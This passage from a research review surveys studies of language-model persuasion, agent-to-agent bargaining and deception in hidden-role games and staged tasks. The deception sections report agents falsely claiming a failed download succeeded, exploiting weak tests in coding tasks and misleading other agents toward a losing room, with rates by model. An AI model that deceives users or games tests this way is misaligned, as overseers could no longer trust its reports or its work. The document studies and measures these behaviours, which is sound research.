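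Chen and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that more facts always persuade better. They used the same information prompt and found that its effect depended on the model. In November, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to do something specific, such as sign a petition, and conversations with more of these requests showed larger changes of opinion. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with persuasion. These findings are only correlations, and a model may suggest a petition once someone already agrees with it. The drop in GPT-5's effect doesn't have this problem, because it was measured using random assignment.

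### Persuading without planning

If persuasion depends mostly on information, a model might persuade people while understanding very little about them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game. A persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

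The game is designed to punish a persuader who says everything. The target initially prefers C, but switches to B if it learns all four missing facts. It chooses A only if it learns the two facts that favour A and not the other two. The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the "shown" version, but has to ask in the "hidden" version.

Moore and colleagues compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders on three kinds of target. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would succeed at most about 10% of the time.

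| Target | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: humans | Shown: o3 | Shown: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that follows fixed rules | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 was about three times as successful as humans when it could see the target's knowledge and wishes, but no better than chance when it had to discover them. Matching known preferences to known facts is a logic puzzle, which reasoning training should help with. Asking the right questions first is closer to what people usually mean by social skill. When the target's knowledge and wishes were hidden, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while humans disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1.

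o3 no longer needed to ask questions when its targets were people. When people played assigned values, it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won about half of the games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have convinced the program just 2% of the time.

These results call for caution. With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the shown games, and one cell of the table is based on 18 games. The researchers also had to discard about 60% of the games with human targets, mostly because the target made a first choice that did not fit their values. The program never volunteered anything, which may have put o3 at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead. o3 dates from April 2025, so a newer model might ask better questions.

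Still, the results fit well with the small benefit from personalisation and with the throughput test. They suggest that these experiments measure, in good part, the ability to recall relevant facts and state them clearly, which a model could acquire from the same pre-training that teaches it to code. That would explain why larger models persuade better. The persuasion is still real. It also involves more than recall, since the slowed AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

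The human targets also made persuasion easier for o3. They could volunteer what they wanted, and they may have gone along with its proposal when it left them no worse off. In about a fifth of the games with assigned values, the person's choice was better for them than the one the program would have made. A persuader can rely on such cooperation much less when every gain for one side is a loss for the other.

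## Bargaining between AI agents

When two AI agents negotiate a price, human resistance to persuasion doesn't limit their scores. Among models from the same developer, the more capable one usually gets the better deal. The relationship between capability and bargaining results is weaker when comparing models from different developers, and it is hard to see in a game that tests whether a model can refuse to give money away.

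### A bargain in numbers

Suppose an object cost its seller 40 tokens to make, and a buyer will pay at most 60. These are the two sides' *limits*, and the *surplus* is the 20 tokens between them. At a price of 52, the seller gains 12 tokens and the buyer gains 8. At 45, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 15.

Reaching a deal here *creates* 20 tokens of value, whatever the price. The price determines how much of that value each side *claims*. An agent can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, an agent that accepts every offer within its limit will create all the value available but may claim almost none.

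Agents have more ways to create value when they negotiate more than one term. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit costs 30 to make and retails for 60, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be around 40 units or around 80. If demand is around 40, an order of 40 units produces an expected surplus of about 960, while an order of 60 produces only about 595 because many goods go unsold. The payment moves money between the two sides without changing the total surplus.

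### Creating value

Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main comparison, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Share of possible surplus created | Negotiations ending in a deal that one side should expect to lose money on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% |

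The stronger tiers did better on both measures. The gap in losing deals was very large and came mostly from the two models without reasoning training. GPT-4o-mini made a losing deal in 36% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%, compared with only 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that can reason. In about four-fifths of the losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The buyer had failed to calculate or check a sum, so this part of bargaining is close to a technical skill.

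After Liang and Xu excluded the losing deals, a model's tier accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much surplus the remaining deals created. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason did not raise its surplus, though it was already at 98% and had little room to improve.

A harder test of creating value involves six parties who must agree on five issues in a building project. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this test, which another team published in 2024. Of the 720 possible deals in the basic game, only 55 satisfy enough parties to pass, and 12 satisfy all six.

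Reasoning training seems to help a great deal in bargaining. Llama 3.3 70B reached a passing deal in 60% of its 20 games but never satisfied everyone. A Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model passed in 90% and satisfied everyone in 65%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between satisfying everyone in 0 games out of 20 and in 13.

But the game may reward search more than social skill. The researchers wrote a simple program in which each party in turn alters the last proposal until it meets that party's own minimum. The program satisfied all six parties 47% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

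The rankings of the other models were unstable. Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-72B scored 80% and 85% in the basic game, but 0% and 80% in another version. GPT-4o mini's score ranged from 5% to 65% depending on which planning steps the researchers included in the prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the test can't support an objective ranking of models. That seems right for models of similar ability, especially since 20 games give a margin of error of about 20 points.

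### Claiming value

The best-known evidence that more capable models get better prices is from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models bought and sold cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, got 17.4% off the retail price when buying from GPT-3.5, but gave only 3.0% off when selling to it. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled on 6.1% off.

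Zhu and colleagues calculated a negotiation score from the discount a model won as a buyer, how well it resisted discounts as a seller, and its total profit. The score correlated at 0.93 with MMLU and at 0.87 with MATH, a set of competition problems.

These correlations are based on very few models. The appendix that reports them mentions six but doesn't state how many were used. If all six were, the 95% confidence interval is 0.48 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.93, and 0.20 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.87.

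The nine models in the study also ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, and such a wide range probably inflates the correlations, as it did for EQ-Bench. The weakest models had trouble with the basic rules. As buyers, GPT-3.5 went over budget in 6% of negotiations and Qwen2.5-7B in 12%, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

A second experiment in the study is more convincing because its models differed mainly in size. Six Qwen2.5 models, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, bargained with one another and with DeepSeek-R1. The larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

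The best model in this study depends on the measure. o3 got the best prices in both roles but closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

### Project Deal

The most realistic of these experiments used people's own belongings. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the employees.

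Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know about the two models until they had completed a survey. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

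Opus did better than Haiku on most measures:

- It closed about two more deals per person.
- As a seller, it got $2.68 more for the same item.
- As a buyer, it paid $2.45 less.

These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Because models were assigned at random, the extra deals are good evidence that the model made the difference. The price estimates are slightly weaker evidence because they cover only items that sold, and Opus may have been better at finding promising trades. As in the persuasion experiments, random assignment can't show which difference between the two models mattered.

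People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, deals made by Opus were rated 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people it is also compatible with about three-quarters of users preferring Opus.

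### Same developer or different developers

The results are most consistent when both models come from the same developer, as two further studies help to show. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 rounds between six models from 2024, using the limits of 40 and 60 from the example above. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below. Liang and Xu also had GPT-5.2 bargain with the smaller GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller.

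| Developer | Models | How the stronger model did | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Six sizes of Qwen2.5 | Better prices in both roles as size increases | Zhu and colleagues |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash | Won 60% of rounds as seller and 63% as buyer; Flash won 5% and 42% | Jeon and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | Took 59% of the surplus, averaged over both roles | Liang and Xu |
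| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | $2.68 more as seller, $2.45 less as buyer | Anthropic |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini are both recent reasoning models, and the stronger one still won, so the link with general ability does not come only from comparing a wide range of models.

The pattern is less clear across models from different developers. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had six models play 120 games in each role, again with limits of 40 and 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller and a poor buyer. General ability can't explain why a model would be good at only one side of the same bargain. GPT-4.1 mini did far worse than GPT-4.1. That gap is in the same direction as in the table above, but it is much larger than the two models' similar scores on general tests would suggest.

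When Liang and Xu had the three flagships bargain with one another, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 57% of the surplus across both roles, GPT-5.2 49% and Qwen3-Max 44%. They conclude that a model's developer can matter more than its capability. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because a flagship is only the best of its developer's own models. If Qwen3-Max was the least capable of the three, we would expect it to come last if bargaining skill rises with general ability.

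Post-training probably contributes to the differences between developers by giving models different bargaining habits, such as how high they open. In 100 games that Gemini 2.5 Pro played against itself, the seller's first offer correlated at 0.91 with the final price. Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers tended to open at round numbers such as 50, whatever the object had cost them. A habit of opening 10 tokens higher could gain a seller more than a good deal of extra reasoning would.

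### Models that bargain with themselves

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM Rationalis?* that the ability to negotiate does not improve with better models. They used the sale of a house in which the seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Pairs of people in an earlier experiment had typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, settled between $225,000 and $228,500.

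The study compared models with people, but each model bargained only with a copy of itself, so the prices are almost useless as a measure of skill. At $225,000, one copy gets the entire $10,000 surplus and the other gets nothing. Averaged over both roles, every model gets exactly half. A low price shows that the model is better at buying than at selling, or more inclined to give way as a seller, but not whether it would beat another model.

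Liang and Xu's results show that bargaining games between copies of the same model can be misleading. Qwen3-Max took 91% of the surplus when it bought from its own copy, but came last against the other two flagship models. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with its copy, but beat both rivals.

Shah and colleagues have better evidence of poor bargaining. When selling, three of the four models often revealed their limit early, against their instructions. The researchers also varied each side's bargaining power. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no need to hurry, and a strong buyer had other houses to choose from. The price should be higher when the seller is strong.

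| Model | Median price with a strong seller | Median price with a strong buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | $232,500 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

Only GPT-4.1 mini moved in the right direction. o4-mini, the one reasoning model, moved a long way in the wrong direction, which is some evidence against the idea that reasoning ability carries over to bargaining. But the prompts did not change either side's limit, so a model that based its price only on the limits had no reason to change it.

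Bargaining power did affect the price when Liang and Xu expressed it as a number. They told both agents how much of its payoff each side would lose with every extra round. Buyers took 40% of the surplus when they lost much more from delay than the seller did, and 71% when the seller lost much more. Bargaining theory predicts about 13% and 91%, so the shares moved in the right direction but by much less than predicted. The models may use a stated rate of loss more easily than a description of someone's circumstances, which again makes the easier version look more like a technical task.

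### Warm and competitive agents

An agent's behavior can matter about as much as its underlying model. In the largest competition so far, Vaccaro and colleagues had 286 people write prompts for negotiating agents, which took part in 182,812 negotiations. Shah and colleagues report that agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and created more value in negotiations where both sides could gain.

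Warmth is less useful for claiming value. Jeon and colleagues gave their agents different personalities and found that competitive sellers won 65% of rounds, cooperative sellers 16%, and sellers with no assigned personality 33%. The 49-point gap between competitive and cooperative sellers is not much smaller than the 63-point gap between the best and worst models in the seller's role. Competitive buyers also did better than cooperative ones, but by only 21 points.

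In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. One explanation is that a few remarks in an interview changed the agents' behaviour less than the explicit personalities assigned by Jeon and colleagues did. Another is that the agents could look for a different trading partner, which limits what anyone can gain by bargaining hard.

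These results complicate comparisons with coding scores, because a model may get a poor price because it tends to be agreeable rather than because it lacks skill, as with GPT-5-mini in *SOCIALGYM*. If a one-line instruction to be competitive improves the price, the model already had at least some bargaining ability.

### Asking for money and keeping it

In another game, the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game (AREG), one agent tries to get money from another, which tries to keep it. Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim found in *AREG* that models were generally better at resisting than at persuading, and that the two abilities correlated at only 0.33, which suggests they are largely separate social skills.

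A larger follow-up, *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), found an even weaker link. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games in which the holder started with $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible, though it could donate if it judged that reasonable. The agents' success rates in the two roles correlated at 0.14. With only fifteen agents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate link is still possible.

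The holder influenced the result far more than the requester did. The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the requester's for 2%. Part of that gap came from a few extreme agents, including two that the researchers had trained to persuade. Without those two and the three holders that never lost, the figures were 22% and 4%.

The good holders stood out mostly because they refused the first request. This looks more like a habit than a skill, and a small amount of training can instill it. Sadab and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 842 replies from two Grok models that almost never gave anything away. The share of its money that it lost fell from 95% to 1%. Training can also remove the habit. Qwen3-8B's losses rose from 12% to 84% after the researchers trained it on 8,000 persuasive conversations containing almost no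 refusals.

Claude Opus 4.6 had outdone the charity canvassers and was one of the stronger requesters, but as a holder it gave away 30% of its money. It may have given because it found the appeals reasonable, which the rules allowed. The weak correlation in AREG could therefore reflect differences in generosity between models rather than a real separation between two bargaining skills.

In a game where both sides want to trade, by contrast, win rates as seller and as buyer correlate at 0.78 across Jeon and colleagues' six models. With so few models, the correlation is uncertain, and its 95% interval extends slightly below zero. But neither side has a charitable reason to give money away, so the result is less likely to depend on how generous a developer has trained its model to be.

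## Games and staged tasks that test deception

Hidden-role games and staged tasks test deception more directly than bargaining, where an agent can get a good price without lying. Some players in hidden-role games have to deceive to win, so the results mostly reflect ability. Staged tasks mostly measure willingness, because they give a model a chance to mislead someone without instructing it to do so. More capable models usually do better in hidden-role games, though it is unclear how much of this comes from lying well. Willingness to deceive has no consistent relationship with capability and differs greatly between models of similar strength.

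### Three skills in one game

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) designed Mini-Mafia, a very simple hidden-role game for language models. It has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The town wins if they arrest the mafioso.

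The detective and the mafioso normally vote for each other, so the surviving villager decides the game after hearing two players accuse each other. The mafioso has to deceive, the detective has to get a true secret across, and the villager has to work out who is lying. Costa and Vicente give each model a separate score for each skill and combine the scores in one formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

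Here p is the mafioso's chance of winning, m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If d is one unit higher than m, the mafioso wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. When v is 0, the villager does no better than chance. The formula also predicted results for combinations of models that Costa and Vicente had left out when fitting it, with a squared error 77% lower than that of a constant guess of 50%.

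Ten models played 14,000 games, and the best model differed by role. Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, was the best villager, voting correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025, voted correctly 50.6% of the time, no better than chance and worse than two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one game, it told the detective it was leaning towards believing her, then voted to arrest her.

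The best detective in Mini-Mafia was GPT-5 Mini, which revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of games. In 70% of games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. Staying silent is a mistake for a detective in Mini-Mafia, but in Chameleon, players who know the secret word lose by saying too much. Secret-keeping should therefore be scored separately from deceiving and detecting deception.

### SocialGym and general ability

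*SOCIALGYM* is the broadest set, with 22 games that ten models played over 4,588 episodes. The games include the Prisoner's Dilemma, bargaining, bluffing with hidden dice, six hidden-role games and two games of shifting alliances. In the hidden-role games, one model plays every member of a team, and in each pairing both models play each side equally often. The rules determine who wins, so scoring doesn't require judging how convincing a lie was.

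He and colleagues compared the models' rankings in these games with those on outside tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test general knowledge and reasoning, and PrivacyLens tests whether a model recognises when it shouldn't pass on private information. The table gives rank correlations, which depend on the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between their scores.

| Measure in the games | MMLU-Pro and GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | PrivacyLens |
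|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in hidden-role games | 0.81 and 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Rating in simple matrix games | 0.56 and 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Rating in economic games | −0.05 and 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Keeping the secret in Chameleon | 0.34 to 0.51 | – | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Keeping the secret in Spyfall | 0.34 to 0.51 | – | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The top row is decent evidence that general reasoning helps in hidden-role games. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the rating combines results from the deceiving and detecting sides. None of the outside tests measures coding.

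The sample is also small, with only ten models, so every figure in the table has a wide margin of error. None of the ten is a leading model; seven are open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the strongest of the other three is GPT-5-mini. Such a wide range of sizes tends to inflate correlations, as it did for EQ-Bench.

The economic ratings are almost unrelated to the general tests. They come from only two competitive games and are less reliable than most of the other ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between random halves of the data. But that noise would only reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.66, so it can't fully explain the result. GPT-5-mini's willingness to accept poor offers probably contributes.

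Secret-keeping scores correlate much more strongly with scores on FANToM, which tests whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation, than with general knowledge. This makes sense because a player who keeps a secret has to remember who doesn't know it. In Chameleon, five of the ten models gave the secret word itself as their clue in at least one game, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did.

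But the two stronger models often named the word later, during the discussion, GPT-5-mini in 70% of games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that all four pointed to rugby. A caught Chameleon can still win by guessing the word. It guessed correctly in 63% of games when someone had named the word and in 15% when nobody had. The prompt didn't warn the players that the Chameleon could read their messages, though a person would probably have realised it.

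The models' ability to detect opponents improved more clearly with general strength. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast about three-quarters of their daytime votes against a werewolf when they played villagers in Werewolves, a larger relative of Mini-Mafia. Random voting would hit a werewolf 43% of the time. The four smallest models did not reliably beat that rate, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 16%.

Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but ranked first in Sheriff of Nottingham, where merchants smuggle goods past an inspector. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, whereas GPT-5-mini inspected 20% and accepted the bribe for the rest. Accepting a bribe earned the inspector slightly more gold than inspecting did, but the smuggler gained even more, and the game ranks players by gold. GPT-5-mini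 may therefore have lost because it tried to earn more gold rather than finish ahead of the other players, even if it could tell who was smuggling.

A model's rating also depends on the strategy advice in its prompt. He et al. had GPT-5-mini play Werewolves against itself ten times and write a strategy guide from those games. With the guide in its prompt, its win rate as the werewolves rose from 37% to 67%. A guide it wrote from the rules alone cut the rate to 18%. The model itself did not change, so the 37% was well below what it could do. The same method made little difference in Spyfall and Resistance.

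### Winning as an impostor

In the video game Among Us, crewmates do chores around a map while impostors kill them one by one. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whether to eject a suspect. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in their paper *Among Us*, built a text version with five crewmates and two impostors and ran 2,054 games with 18 models. They gave the models only the rules, with no advice on how to deceive. They define lying as knowingly saying something false, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead for advantage. An impostor who changes the subject with a true remark is therefore deceiving without lying.

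Each model had one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were far better impostors than the other models, but as crewmates they were only about as good as smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection, which would make it harder to use AI models to catch other models lying.

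The design may exaggerate that difference. Each game mixed models at random, so a model was one of two impostors or one of five crewmates. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, a model that is 100 points better adds 50 points to an impostor team but only 20 to a crew. That would make it hard to tell good detectives from bad ones. He and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model for the whole team, and did find that stronger models were better detectives.

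Another weakness is that an impostor can win without fooling anyone, by killing quickly and staying out of sight. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) therefore measured deception separately from winning. Before and after each discussion, every player privately stated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. The impostor got a positive deception score if the crewmates' suspicion of it fell during the discussion, and a negative score if their suspicion rose. For example, a rise from 30% to 41% gave a score of −0.11.

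Across 8,718 games with 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, every model had a negative average score when it played against copies of itself. In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with how accurately it identified impostors. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with its deception score, and at 0.47 with a measure of survival and progress. Among the open models, larger models were better at detection but not at deception. This is nearly the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found.

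An impostor can deceive well and still get a negative score, because crewmates share evidence in a discussion, and that should raise suspicion of the guilty player. A fair test would compare the impostor with one who stayed silent.

The models with a reasoning version illustrate another problem with the games against copies. The maximum detection score is 1, which means perfectly accurate beliefs.

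| Model | Detection, without → with reasoning | Deception, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818 → 0.851 | −0.034 → −0.116 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845 → 0.856 | −0.078 → −0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809 → 0.822 | −0.037 → −0.056 |

Reasoning seems to make all three models better at detecting deception and worse at deceiving, but the impostors with reasoning also faced crewmates with reasoning, who were harder to fool. Across all 21 models, the detection and deception scores from these games correlate at about −0.75, so much of a model's deception score may reflect how well its copies detect deception.

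The games between different models are better evidence, but they cover only 74 of the 380 possible pairings of crew and impostor. Mirakhor also gave the impostors a lot of help. After each kill, the software supplied a plausible alibi and a choice of three kinds of lie. It also blocked any message in which the impostor gave itself away, which prevented the confessions that had spoiled many earlier games. This help replaced some of the impostor's own planning, where a more capable model might have had the greatest advantage.

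The two studies are compatible if reasoning models are better at playing the impostor overall, including choosing when to strike and where to be seen, but not much better at talking their way out of suspicion. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) also found that talk mattered little. In 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2, impostors mostly gave vague answers and rarely told outright lies. They became more evasive under pressure, but this wasn't reliably linked to winning. Because the study tested only one fairly weak model, it can't show whether stronger models benefit more from lying.

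### Influence and theory of mind

Skill at reading other players may also matter less than expected in games with conflicting interests. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) ran 928 games with eight models, from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to GPT-5. In every round, the players exchanged private messages, predicted each other's moves and then acted. The five games involved forming coalitions, agreeing on a schedule, sharing a limited resource, eliminating rivals and choosing the highest number that nobody else picked.

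GPT-5 had the highest rating, and larger models beat smaller ones in both families that included more than one size. The gaps between models shrank without the messages, which suggests that communication accounts for much of the stronger models' advantage.

The researchers then checked which behaviours predicted who would do better in a match. The two best predictors were influencing other players and being easy to predict, followed by adapting to earlier rounds. The weakest were planning several steps ahead and theory of mind, measured by how accurately a player predicted others' actions.

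This fits the finding that o3 persuaded people while asking them very little. But the evidence on influence is partly circular, because another model scored influence by how much each conversation changed a player's reasoning and decisions, and a player who changes others' decisions is already close to achieving its goal. The value of being predictable is more surprising. Partners can cooperate more easily with a player whose next move they can foresee, so skill at concealment may be of little use in many social situations.

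### Models and human liars

Few studies compare models with human deceivers. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people recruited online. GPT-4 Turbo guessed the two mafia players from the transcripts. It got at least one right in 52% of its attempts on GPT-4o's games and 59% on the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people.

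The difference is too small to support that conclusion. Random guessing would score 38% on GPT-4o's games and 40% on the human ones, so part of the gap comes from the number of players. The percentages also count each game once for every day of play, and even if those attempts were independent, a 6-point gap could easily be chance. By the fourth day, the order had reversed, with 78% for GPT-4o and 63% for people, though fewer than ten games of each kind lasted that long.

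The transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to lying. People wrote about 430 words per game and GPT-4o wrote about 30,000, so the suspects in GPT-4o's transcripts may have been harder to find simply because there was more text to search.

### How often models choose to deceive

A model playing Mafia is instructed to deceive. *DECEPEVAL* tests what models do without that instruction, using 1,532 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent has to download a file, but the software reports that the file doesn't exist. The agent can report the failure or claim that the download worked. Each pair has a neutral version and one that adds something that might tempt the agent to deceive, such as a reward, a threat, a lack of checks or a conflicting demand. Claude Fable 5 judged whether each agent had deceived, and it agreed with human volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100.

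*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and found that the link between capability and deception depended on the type of task. When agents used tools and reported the results, stronger models generally deceived less under temptation. In coding tasks, where an agent could exploit the tests instead of solving the problem, stronger models deceived slightly more. In long, multi-step tasks, most models deceived so often that capability made little visible difference.

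The table compares a weaker and a stronger model from each of three developers, using the tempting versions.

| Developer | Weaker → stronger model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 5 | 67% → 36% | 28% → 64% | 97% → 83% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% → 37% | 27% → 32% | 85% → 48% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash → V4-Pro | 78% → 81% | 44% → 22% | 99% → 99% |

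In coding, the rate more than doubles between the two Claude models and halves between the two DeepSeek models. A measure of willingness can also partly reflect ability here, because an agent has to notice that a test is weak before it can exploit it. That might explain why the rate would rise with capability, but it doesn't explain the drop between the DeepSeek models.

The situation often affected the rate of deception more than the choice of model did. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the neutral long tasks and in almost 100% of the tempting ones. In the tool-use tasks, however, a single, subtle incentive led to more deception than four combined. Combining them lowered Claude Opus 5's rate from 59% to 19%, because it refused more of the tasks. Its messages often included safety warnings, so it may have recognised an obvious attempt at manipulation.

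*Four Bridges* shows how far models of similar strength can differ. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room and less to agents that share it. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The prompt says that the information is secret and that every agent should maximise its score, but it doesn't tell the informed agent to deceive.

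*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) ran 49 games with each of eight leading models as the informed agent. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. Within the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, the more capable models were not more honest. GPT-5.6 Sol, one tier above Terra, behaved deceptively in 90% of its games.

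These rates depend on a broad definition of deception. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it stays silent while others head for the death room, as Grok 4.6 mostly did. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually went further and suggested the death room to another agent. But the informed agent made an outright false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 games.

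The definition of deception matters even more in a second version of the game, which adds one sentence telling all four agents that one of them knows where the death room is. On the broad definition, the deception rate fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of games with outright false statements, a narrower definition, rose from 1 to 42, mostly because the informed agent denied knowing anything when others asked. Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of those games.

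Deceiving also brought almost no advantage. The informed agent ended up alone with food in 91% of games, and this rate differed little between honest and deceptive behaviour. *Four Bridges* is therefore a poor test of how well models deceive, though it shows a good deal about what they tend to do.

The two tests even rank models differently on honesty. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived less than Terra in two of *DECEPEVAL*'s three kinds of task but 15 times as often in *Four Bridges*. Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of deception in the tool-use tasks and the highest possible rate in the game. A single "honesty" score for each model would hide these reversals. One reason may be that models treat misleading a rival in a game as fair play but misleading their user as wrong.

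### From one generation to the next

Deceptive ability improved between 2022 and 2023. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, a late version of GPT-3 could not deceive even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 could. In Hoodwinked, a murder game from 2023, GPT-4 avoided being caught as the killer more often than smaller models did. *Lies We Can See* (2026) attributes the stronger models' success in that game to more persuasive discussion. The cause of the improvement is unknown, since GPT-4 was larger, was trained on more text and had different post-training.

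The best evidence for further improvement comes from OpenAI's MakeMeSay, in which o3-mini and GPT-4.5, both from early 2025, did far better than GPT-4o against the same target. Reasoning models' strong results as impostors in Among Us, from the same period, also suggest further improvement.

The newest models in this section, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took part only in the tests of willingness to deceive. The hidden-role games used older or smaller models, and most ratings are relative to the models that took part. This evidence therefore cannot show whether deceptive ability has kept pace with the rapid technical progress of 2026.

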